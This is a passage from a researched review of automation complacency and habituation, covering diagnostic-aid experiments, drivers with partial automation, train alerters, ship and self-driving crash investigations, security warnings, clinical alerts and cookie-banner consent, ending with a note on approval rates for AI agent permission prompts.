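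The people who spotted the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, while those who accepted it had opened 49%. This is better evidence of complacency than a missed failure alone, because the researchers could see who was checking less before the wrong diagnosis.

An early failure can also make people more careful about an aid's diagnoses, if the failure was itself a wrong diagnosis. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave 88 engineering students an aid that was wrong at the end of the session. For half of them, it had also been wrong at the start. Of these 44, 2 accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before. Experiencing a failure therefore seems to reduce automation bias a good deal, although the review *Complacency and bias in human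 use of automation* may be right that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

The early failure also affected the students' behavior for longer than it affected their trust. Their trust in the aid dropped after the failure and slowly recovered as it gave correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. Over the two-hour session, students who had seen it fail opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not.

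The learned-carelessness loop predicts more errors after a longer run of good advice, but the students showed no sign of this. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did after twenty. The difference was not significant, and two hours may be too short for the loop to have much effect.

### People who looked at the evidence and missed it

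Some people open every reading they need and still accept a wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 42 students one of three versions of the aid, and 18 accepted its one wrong diagnosis. Eleven of those 18 had opened everything they needed to see that it was wrong. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard.

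The students who missed the mistake probably didn't notice the contradiction, rather than noticing it and deciding to trust the aid anyway. They spent about as long on each reading as they did when the aid was right. Students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual, presumably because something looked wrong.

In the 88-student experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis and asked what the student had seen. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first reported the results. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened all the necessary readings, and 4 of those 5 could not correctly recall them. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it had been much lower. The fifth student remembered the contradictory readings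 but could give no clear reason for ignoring them.

Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The evidence comes from a handful of people, and a student who has just made a mistake may misremember what was on the screen. But only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had similar trouble recalling the readings, so a generally poor memory for numbers is an unlikely explanation.

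In terms of the cost-benefit rule, these students did all the work of checking and got almost nothing for it. This may also help explain why an early failure reduced errors so much even though it raised the share of readings opened by only about five percentage points. Perhaps students who had seen the aid fail were more attentive to what they opened.

### Should people check everything?

The verification score measures how thoroughly someone checks the aid's diagnosis. Someone who opens every necessary reading can be certain whether the diagnosis is right, but such a thorough check is not always sensible, because its value depends on how often the aid is wrong and how serious a mistake would be. The score includes neither factor.

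In the experiment with three versions of the aid, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses before its one mistake. A student who ordered the wrong repair could recover, but had to keep controlling the faulty equipment by hand until they ordered the right one. Checking delayed the repair, and students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to a communications signal. A student who skipped a reading or two when checking a diagnosis might have been well calibrated. But the researchers had told students to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair, so a student who skipped readings was disregarding an instruction, whether or not it was a good one.

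Whether people seem complacent also depends on which readings they are expected to check. Manzey and colleagues scored the students against two lists, one of every reading useful for checking a diagnosis and one of only those strictly necessary. Students checked fewer of the useful readings as the session went on, but they checked about 93.5% of the necessary ones throughout. This could mean that they were growing complacent or that they were learning which readings they could skip. The researchers favoured the second interpretation and wrote that the change "can be seen as optimization".

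One shortcut the students took was harder to excuse. To verify the most complicated faults, they had to open readings and also intervene in the system to see how it responded. Students whose aid carried out the whole repair for them were more likely to skip the intervention, which left them unable to tell two possible faults apart. Whether the extra certainty was worth the effort again depends on the stakes.

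A sensible person can therefore look complacent on this score, and someone who opens every reading without taking any of them in gets full marks. The score is still better than a count of missed failures, because the researchers set the standard before they know the outcome. An experimenter could improve on it by paying people for keeping the oxygen level in range, fining them for wrong repairs, and then calculating which checks were worth making. An employer would find that calculation harder, because nobody has specified how likely failures are or how heavily to penalize mistakes.

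### Is complacency a folk model?

Some critics think the concept of complacency would be flawed even if it were measured better. Sidney Dekker, David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who study human error and the design of complex systems, argued in papers from 2002 and 2004 that several popular ideas in their field were "folk models", everyday notions that pass for scientific explanations. *Human factors and folk models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004) uses automation-induced complacency as its main example.

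Their first complaint was that a folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea down into things researchers can measure. Definitions of complacency do tend to have this problem. In a 2012 conference paper discussed in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Gemma Innes-Jones found that writers had defined it in terms of boredom, overconfidence, contentment and a low index of suspicion, among other things. An investigator who attributes a crash to complacency, and the complacency to overconfidence, has given no new information about the crash by adding the second term.

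Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that nobody can prove a folk model wrong. If the only evidence that a pilot was complacent is that the pilot missed something, every missed failure confirms the theory. People also apply folk models to situations they were never meant to cover. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and incidents involving track workers back to 2005 and found that "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75% of them. Aerossurance, an aviation consultancy, wonders whether investigators were using a convenient label. Walking beside a railway line is also very different from monitoring a gauge while steering a simulated aircraft.

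Calling operators complacent also blames them. Moray and Inagaki, whose objection to the experiments was mainly technical, warned that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, argue more broadly that their field treats people as unreliable components and overlooks how often people make up for bad design. They describe anaesthetic teams who had to rearrange a new monitoring display before every operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They also discuss the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which software pushed the nose down. Nobody had told the pilots that this software existed, so even vigilant pilots would not have known to check it.

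In *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied that many experiments support the ideas the critics had dismissed. They argued that these ideas are distinct from performance and that researchers can measure them through people's behavior, physiology and self-reports. This answers the charge of circularity, as long as researchers measure something other than whether the person missed the failure.

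The reply is convincing for the better experiments. Thackray and Touchstone predicted complacency and their prediction failed, so the idea can be tested. Before the aid had given any wrong advice, the Berlin researchers could already identify people who checked it too little. Dekker and Hollnagel themselves wanted the field to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance, and a record of which readings someone opened is close to what they asked for.

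The critics have a much stronger case against accident reports, because an investigator usually knows that someone missed a warning but has no record of how often that person normally checked or should have checked. Innes-Jones suggests asking instead whether people failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it. In a near miss close to Doncaster in 2015, track workers walked back to their site without having the line closed to trains, because they had walked along it earlier without trouble. They agreed afterwards that they had been complacent. Asking Innes-Jones's question would establish whether they had underestimated the chance of meeting a train or had accepted the risk to save time, and an employer would need to respond differently in each case.

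## What happens over months of use in cars, trains and ships?

Most of the complacency experiments lasted an afternoon or less. The best longer evidence comes from cars with partial automation, which stay in their lane and keep their distance from the vehicle in front while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent such cars to volunteers for about four weeks and filmed them driving. That is still short compared with the years people keep a car.

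### A month with a Volvo

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) followed 29 people from the Boston area who drove a 2017 Volvo S90 as if it were their own. Volvo intended drivers to keep at least one hand on the wheel while using its Pilot Assist system. Analysts noted from highway footage when drivers had both hands off the wheel, and when they were eating, grooming, using a phone or doing anything else that occupied their eyes and hands. The researchers split the drivers into three groups because a Volvo dealership updated the software twice during the project. The table gives the percentage of driving time each group spent on these other activities.

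| Group | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 18.8 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 24.7 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 18.7 | 31.8 | 33.7 |

Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the second fortnight they were more distracted with it, as one would expect if complacency builds up with use. However, group A's increase in distraction with Pilot Assist was not statistically significant, and both groups' later figures come from very little driving. In those two weeks, group A used Pilot Assist for about an hour in total and group B for about 36 minutes. Group B was distracted for 24.7% of that time, or roughly nine minutes, nearly all of it spent on eating, grooming and similar tasks, so one long episode could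 have changed the result.

Group C's drivers were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the start. They had the newest software, the researchers had recruited them for their highway mileage, and their training stressed the system's benefits, while the earlier groups had heard more about its limits. Any of these might explain the difference. The published version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that people adapt sooner if they drive a lot on roads where the system works well. Group C used Pilot Assist for 18 hours in the first fortnight, about three times as long as the other two groups combined used it in the whole month. These drivers may have relaxed within days, too early for a comparison between fortnights to show the change.

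The study has no controlled comparison, because drivers chose when to switch the system on. They may have saved it for easy stretches of road, where they would have done things like eating anyway. Reagan and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing only highway driving above 25 mph, but highway driving is still easier in light traffic.

One figure from this research is easy to misread because its baseline differs between reports. According to a correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the first ten Volvo drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning. In the later analysis of this group, which became group A, the odds in the second fortnight were about 17 times those for manual driving, but about ten times those for Pilot Assist in the first fortnight. The drivers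 had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of their time with Pilot Assist, up from 0.5%.

It is also unclear how much danger the drivers were in. Eating while a system keeps the car in its lane may well be safer than eating without one, and Reagan and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether partial automation makes drivers safer overall. Some of the drop in attention could reflect drivers correctly learning how much they can rely on the system. The worry is that a driver who looks away for longer is more likely to miss the rare hazard that the system cannot handle.

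### Learning what satisfies the car

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by interrupting them with reminders. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how 14 people who had never used partial automation responded to the reminders in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. Over a month, they drove 12,161 miles with Tesla's Autopilot on.

At that time, Autopilot monitored drivers only through a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, the central screen showed a small icon of two hands on a wheel, with a flashing blue light and an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. A driver who did nothing for about 15 seconds usually heard a tone, and then more tones. Finally, the car slowed and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

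The drivers received 3,858 reminders, 98% of which ended at the silent first stage. From the first week to the fourth, silent reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while reminders that escalated fell by 64%. Around the silent reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and drivers spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. They had apparently learned how long they could stop driving before the car issued a reminder, and how little they had to do to clear it.

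Drivers looked at the road for 77% of the ten seconds before a silent reminder, 56% of the time during it and 74% of the ten seconds after it. During the reminder, they looked instead at the screen where it appeared. Most then nudged the wheel or turned a dial on it, and in 126 cases they moved the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. By the fourth week, drivers who let go of the wheel after a reminder did so about a second sooner than in the first week.

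Where the film showed the driver's hands, 52% of the silent reminders came when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but presumably wasn't turning it enough. Drivers who are repeatedly reminded to do what they are already doing have good reason to treat the reminders as a chore.

Still, the reminders made the longest spells of inattention rarer, and lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall largely reflects that one person's learning. Mueller and colleagues conclude that robust safeguards can make people drive more safely. The data support this up to a point, but the drivers learned best to do what the sensor measured. IIHS president David Harkey makes a similar point in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) about drivers who learn that paying attention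 means nudging the wheel.

Mueller and colleagues analysed the drivers' behavior only around the reminders, so they cannot say whether attention declined over whole trips. The footage was too poor to follow drivers' eyes during about a third of the silent reminders, often because of darkness or sunglasses. All the drivers were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot. The four weeks of data don't show whether their habits had settled or were still changing.

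### The train driver's button

Railways have interrupted drivers in this way for much longer. A dead man's pedal stops a train if the driver's foot comes off it, but the weight of an unconscious driver can hold it down. A vigilance device, which American railways call an alerter, requires a fresh response at intervals, usually the press of a button or pedal. If the driver doesn't respond, an alarm sounds, and if the driver still doesn't respond, the brakes come on.

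US rules set the interval in seconds at roughly 2,400 divided by the track speed in miles per hour. At 60 mph, the driver has to respond every 40 seconds, or about once every two-thirds of a mile. Moving the throttle or the brake also resets the timer, so a busy driver may seldom need the button. On a quiet five-hour run, a driver might press it more than 400 times.

Railway investigators have long warned that pressing the button can become a reflex, which drivers can perform while drowsy or thinking about something else. The evidence from accidents is mostly indirect. An investigator may find that a driver responded to the device on time and then passed a red signal, but the train's recorder cannot show whether the driver was half asleep, distracted or simply misread the signal. In any of these cases, though, responding on time did not guarantee that the driver was paying attention to the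 line.

The device is much better at detecting a driver who has collapsed than one who is not paying attention, because an unconscious driver cannot keep pressing a button. Problems arise when a railway treats the press as proof of attention. Unpredictable checks might be harder to answer by rhythm alone, although a driver could still answer them without looking at the track.

### What steering sensors and cameras miss

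A steering sensor has the same weakness as the train driver's button, since a person can nudge the wheel while reading a phone. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes or head measures something closer to attention. But *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (March 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which the cars had such cameras. The report is by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them.

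Both cars were Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on approved highways and monitors the driver's gaze. In San Antonio in February 2024, one of them hit a stationary car at about 75 mph and killed the stationary car's driver. In the last five seconds before impact, the Ford's driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. BlueCruise gave its first warning after a driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and each brief glance at the road restarted the count.

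The driver had received two warnings in the 30 seconds before the crash, one of them eight seconds before impact. The NTSB estimates that he spent 14 to 20 of those 30 seconds looking away from the road.

Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars and killed their drivers. The camera system recorded the Ford's driver as looking towards the windscreen for the final five seconds, but investigators think she was probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When they had a volunteer look at a phone in the same place in a similar car, the system consistently classified him as looking through the windscreen. The crash had other causes besides this flaw in the monitoring. The driver was impaired by substance use and was travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone.

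Europe's car safety rating programme, Euro NCAP, has stricter requirements. To earn a top rating, a car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds at a time or for a total of ten seconds out of 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. By the NTSB's estimate, the San Antonio driver was well over the ten-second limit. The EU has also required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026.

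The United States had no equivalent standard when the NTSB reported. The board recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) require partially automated cars to warn drivers about repeated short glances away from the road and to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight.

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot found that in 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. This suggests that many of the drivers were not watching. But the crash data can't be used to estimate how often Autopilot users are inattentive, because it leaves out drivers who saw a hazard and braked in time. NHTSA blamed a mismatch between "weak usage controls" and a system whose abilities encouraged drivers to trust it.

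Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's controls. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), at least 20 crashes later involved cars that had received the fix. When NHTSA tested the update with the camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began. NHTSA then opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate.

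Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that a member of Congress was still pressing for action in September 2026. He cited 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, including 17 from that year. The videos don't establish how common this is, but they suggest that drivers can still get around the safeguards. In March, NHTSA stepped up a separate investigation of 3.2 million Teslas with the company's more capable Full Self-Driving system, over concerns that the system may fail to detect problems or warn drivers when visibility is poor.

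### Thirty-four hours off course

Drivers who nudge a wheel know they are doing it to meet a machine's requirement, whereas the officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty thought they were checking their position. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with an autopilot that steered by positions from a GPS receiver. Soon after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading, and so did not account for wind and current pushing the ship sideways.

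The receiver gave a brief alarm and then displayed small letters to indicate the change, but nobody acted on them. For about 34 hours, the officers regularly plotted the ship's position using the receiver's incorrect data, so the ship appeared to be on course each time. They also had Loran-C, a radio-based navigation system, but they kept it as a backup for when the GPS failed and didn't compare the two.

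On the second evening, the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected the one marking the route to Boston, but it was a different buoy. The officer who took over from him never saw the next buoy on the route, but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported lights that should not have been there, and then discoloured water ahead. The ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where the officers believed it was, but nobody was hurt.

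In its 1997 report, the NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. It also blamed the cruise line's inadequate training and the design of the bridge system. The autopilot was not designed to detect that the receiver had stopped using satellites. It compared the receiver's position with its own estimate, but both now came from the same speed and heading data, so they agreed.

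An officer who has seen the GPS work on voyage after voyage might reasonably blame a missing buoy on a poor radar echo, even though the missed clues look obvious to anyone who already knows where the ship was. Investigators write reports about ships that run aground, and other crews may have neglected the same comparison for years and arrived safely. The report can therefore show in detail how the checks failed on this voyage, but not how often such neglect leads to an accident.

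### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had one operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the automation failed. The NTSB found that the operator's phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She was looking down for most of the last six seconds and looked up about one second before the impact.

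The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

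In its 2019 report, the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It also held Uber responsible for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its operators and a lack of adequate means of dealing with complacency. It criticised Arizona for weak oversight of testing.

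Uber had earlier put two people in each test car, but removed the second some months before the crash. The remaining operator then had nobody beside her to notice that she had stopped watching. The company had a camera inside the car, but the NTSB found that managers rarely reviewed the recordings to see whether operators were following the rules.

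## Why do people accept consent requests without reading them?

Computer users can click "I accept" by reflex, just as train drivers can press an alerter's button. Software companies have asked for that click for decades, first on licence agreements and later on cookie banners. People who click without reading may have stopped noticing the requests. But they may also not mind what the company is proposing, or the design may make it hard to choose anything else.

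Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, ran a field experiment on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, who presumably cared more than most people about what they agreed to. They varied three features of a typical consent dialog to make twelve versions (2 × 2 × 3). Some versions asked politely, and some had button labels that made it clear the decision was voluntary.

In Böhme and Köpsell's experiment, polite requests and voluntary-sounding buttons made people less likely to agree, although social psychologists had found the opposite effect for politeness. The more the dialog resembled an end-user licence agreement, the more readily users accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that licence agreements, which block an installation until the person accepts, had trained people to accept anything that looked similar. Politeness did seem to persuade a few users, but it also made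 the dialog look less like a licence agreement, so fewer people accepted automatically, and this second effect was larger.

One study recorded how long users took to respond and whether they opened the online help, to separate considered answers from automatic ones. Someone who answers faster than anyone could read the text can't have read it, while someone who takes longer and consults the help has probably thought about it. A slow answer is harder to interpret because the person may have been doing something else, and a fast answer may come from someone who decided long ago how to respond to such requests. These differences should roughly average out over thousands of users, so response time is more useful for comparing versions of a dialog than for judging one person's click.

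The experiment compared dialogs but did not compare people by how many licence agreements they had seen, so the idea that these agreements trained users to accept is an inference. Some users may also have accepted a dialog that looked like a licence agreement because they thought they had to.

### How the habit spreads

Böhme and Köpsell suspected that people carried the habit over from licence agreements to more important decisions about safety and privacy. Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested for this kind of carry-over in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019). They paid 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a notification showed participants their score, and they had to click "continue". Then, without notice, a security warning replaced the notification. Some participants saw it after their first picture, before any notifications, and others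 after their fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14.

One warning, a request for the person's location, looked very much like the score notification. The share of people who clicked through it rose from about 25% to about 46% after 14 notifications, a 2.6-fold increase in the odds. The odds roughly doubled for a request to install a browser extension, which looked fairly similar. They did not change significantly for two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and one about opening a spreadsheet with macros.

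People might have been tired by the time they reached the fifteenth picture. To check, the researchers showed some participants a yellow duck instead of a warning. People who saw the duck late did not respond to it significantly faster than people who saw it early, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation.

The warnings' appearance is a less certain explanation for the difference between them. Only about 3% of people clicked through the message about saving a program even when it came early, perhaps because it made no sense in a picture-sorting task. People also responded to that message faster when it came late. The researchers treat this change as no different from zero, but it is statistically significant in their own figures (p = 0.021).

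If resemblance does matter, then when software companies give all their dialogs a consistent look, people who dismiss routine notifications are also practicing dismissing the rare important one. The same may be true of an AI agent's approval prompts.

### What repetition does to attention

People can begin to habituate to a warning after seeing it just once. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, and kept falling after that. According to the usual theory, the brain stores a model of what it has seen, and when something matches that model, the person relies on memory and looks less closely.

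*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked people's attention to warnings over a working week. Fifteen people spent about half an hour a day in a scanner, looking at 260 images of warnings and ordinary software, while an eye tracker counted how many times their gaze came to rest. The average fell from 9.1 times per warning on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

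People who look at a warning less don't necessarily make worse decisions, since they may recognise it at a glance and still obey it. The researchers therefore also ran a field experiment, in which 102 students used their own phones to download and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. The researchers had built the app store but told the students that somebody else ran it. Before each download, the store listed the app's permissions. The researchers told the students to reject any app that could charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on this list before they started.

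The students saw fewer than five of these permission lists a day on average, and more than a third of the lists included a forbidden permission. At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warning always looked the same rejected only 55%, although they knew the rule and saw the warnings far less often than people in the scanner did.

### Making a warning harder to ignore

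For 47 of the students, the warning's appearance changed each time, and half of the designs were animated. This group also began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps, and after three weeks it still rejected 76%. The changing designs prevented about two-thirds of the decline, and the benefit lasted throughout the experiment.

Vance and colleagues had 16 designs and introduced a new set of four every four days, so their supply lasted about three weeks. A company that wanted the same benefit for a year would have to keep creating designs or reuse old ones, and the experiment doesn't show whether reused designs would work. People might also learn to ignore the designs even when they keep changing.

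The risky apps did the students no harm, so the students may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that ignoring the changing warnings was equally harmless, yet students went on obeying most of them. That is good evidence that appearance matters, but false alarms could still explain part of the decline in both groups. Students also had a practical reason to accept, because rejecting an app meant finding another one to review.

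Another approach is to make people interact with the important part of a message. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) had people respond to the same pop-up repeatedly, then changed the text in one field. With an ordinary pop-up, people who had seen it many times were only a third as likely to respond to the change as people who had seen it a few times. They also tested "attractors", features that draw or force attention to the field. More people responded to the change when an attractor delayed dismissal of the pop-up, but some attractors worked less well after many repetitions. The two that kept working made people interact with the text.

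Such a design burdens people every time, even when nothing has changed. A bank could justify that for a large transfer to a new account, but a website could hardly justify it for cookies. The design also ensures only that people notice the text, not that they understand it or care about it.

### Why doctors dismiss alerts

People may also dismiss a message because they learn nothing useful from it. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York City to try to separate the possible causes. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

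If overload is the cause, clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they have more patients, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts. If repetition dulls their response, they should accept a new alert less often the longer it has been in use.

Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians' workload, measured by numbers of patients and appointments, made no significant difference to how often they accepted reminders. With each additional reminder per appointment, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Because the study compared clinicians with one another, other differences between them could explain some of these results.

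They then looked at six newly introduced reminders and found no general decline over time. Only a flu vaccination reminder had an early peak followed by a fall, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

This seems to conflict with the experiments on security warnings, but the typical clinician was already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year. If habits spread between similar-looking messages, clinicians may have been half-ignoring each new reminder from its first day, which would leave little room for a decline. Ancker and colleagues accept that this heavy exposure may have hidden an effect. Six reminders are also very few. In an earlier trial they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

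It is also hard to tell whether clinicians dismiss repeated reminders out of habit or for good reason. After they dismissed a reminder once, they dismissed about 88% of its later repeats for the same patient, but a doctor who had a good reason the first time probably still had it. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, which could reflect extreme habituation, but doctors often have information about a patient that the software lacks.

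Timing matters too. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), hospital staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Most of the reminders in the New York study appeared at that moment.

### What a cookie banner's design can do

A high acceptance rate on a cookie banner doesn't prove that visitors are habituated. They may be happy to accept tracking, or unable to find the button that refuses it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires consent to be informed, freely given and expressed by "a clear affirmative act". Yet *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz et al., 2019) examined 1,000 banners from popular European websites in August 2018 and found that about 86% offered either no options or only a confirmation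 button. About 57% used colour, pre-ticked boxes or hidden settings to steer people towards accepting.

The researchers then experimented on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. The site rotated the banners among visitors, so each group should have been about equally habituated to cookie banners. Large differences between the groups must therefore come from the banners' design.

The banner's position greatly affected whether visitors responded at all. About 37% responded to a banner in the bottom left corner, but only 3% responded to a bar across the top, probably because the corner banner covered more of what they wanted to read.

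Defaults had an even stronger effect. When the banner listed categories of cookies or individual companies and the boxes were already ticked, about 30% of mobile visitors and 10% of desktop visitors accepted everything. When the boxes started empty, fewer than 0.1% did. A visitor who always clicks "submit" without reading agrees to everything on the first banner and to nothing optional on the second. Among such visitors, the acceptance rate mostly reflects which default the designer chose.

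In a follow-up survey with 110 responses, visitors commonly said they had agreed because they thought they could not use the site otherwise. That belief was false, and getting them to pay closer attention to the button would not correct it.

Researchers disagree about how much button colour matters. Utz and colleagues found that highlighting the "accept" button raised acceptance among mobile visitors from 39% to 51% when it was the only button on the banner. *Cookie Disclaimers* (Berens, Dietmann and colleagues, 2022) found no significant effect from highlighting "accept" when an equally accessible alternative was next to it, although the wording of the alternative did matter. Colour may have more influence when people have no easy way to refuse.

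*Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2019) reports an experiment with 150 students. Those who saw a highlighted default button agreed to more uses of their data, remembered their choices less well and regretted them more. Their regret suggests that their clicks did not match what they wanted.

*Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that tested both design and repetition. American volunteers installed a browser extension that showed them randomly chosen cookie banners for a week and, where possible, applied their choices on the websites they visited. When a banner presented every option equally, people accepted all cookies 61% of the time. Many people evidently accept tracking even when the design doesn't steer them. Hiding "reject all" behind an extra click reduced rejections by 9.4 percentage points, while putting "accept all" at the top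 of the list raised acceptance by at most 3.8 points.

Half of the volunteers saw a banner at most once every ten minutes and the other half at most once an hour, but their choices did not differ significantly. This is evidence, though not decisive, against the idea that more frequent requests make people accept more. People who have dismissed banners for years may need more than a week of fewer banners before they start reading them again. In addition, Lin measured people's choices, which can be the same whether or not they read the banner.

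### Does asking more often weaken consent?

Böhme (2011), in *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, argued that every unnecessary request uses up attention that somebody else needs. Economists call this a negative externality, a harm that falls on people outside the transaction. A website loses very little by showing a pointless banner, but its visitors get more practice at clicking without reading, and a bank may lose money when one of them dismisses its fraud warning. On this view, a law that makes every website ask for consent can make each "yes" mean less.

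A common explanation is that companies design consent banners to fail. There is strong evidence that design affects what people choose. In a field experiment with 40 participants, removing the opt-out button from a banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Utz and colleagues concluded that banners which assume agreement unless people opt out are unlikely to produce meaningful consent, and recommended that people opt in by category. Regulators could also ban pre-ticked boxes and hidden "reject" buttons, but these bans would not by themselves reduce how often people are asked.

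But even an honest banner takes time. Lin's volunteers spent an average of 7.3 seconds on the plain one and visited 54 different websites a week. If every site had such a banner, people would spend more than six minutes a week on them, which Lin values at about $4. Lin estimates that the best banner design would be worth $0.60 a week more to each user than current American practice. Letting people decide once in their browser would be worth $3.70 more than an optimal banner whose default everyone understood.

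Lin's optimal banner treats people who close it without choosing as having accepted all cookies, because most people accept when they do choose. Yet 52% of the volunteers thought that closing a banner meant rejecting cookies. Treating closure as acceptance is assumed consent, and it would not meet the GDPR's requirement of an affirmative act. The calculation can favour this design because it counts time saved and average preferences, but not whether each person agreed.

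The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would change both the design and the number of consent requests. People could refuse with a single click, and a website could not ask again for the same purpose for at least six months. Websites, except those of media companies, would also have to respect choices people set in their browsers. This legal duty matters because an earlier browser signal, Do Not Track, failed when websites did not honour it. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law.

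A browser setting could replace dozens of hurried clicks with one decision that people have time to think about. It would also give standing permission to websites they have never seen, so they would need an easy way to change their minds. Habib, Li and colleagues (*Okay, whatever*, 2022) compared 12 consent designs on a mock shopping site and favoured one that blocks the page until people choose, but keeps a button in view so they can change their decision later.

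## How do approvals change as people gain experience with AI agents?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent asks them to approve, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026.

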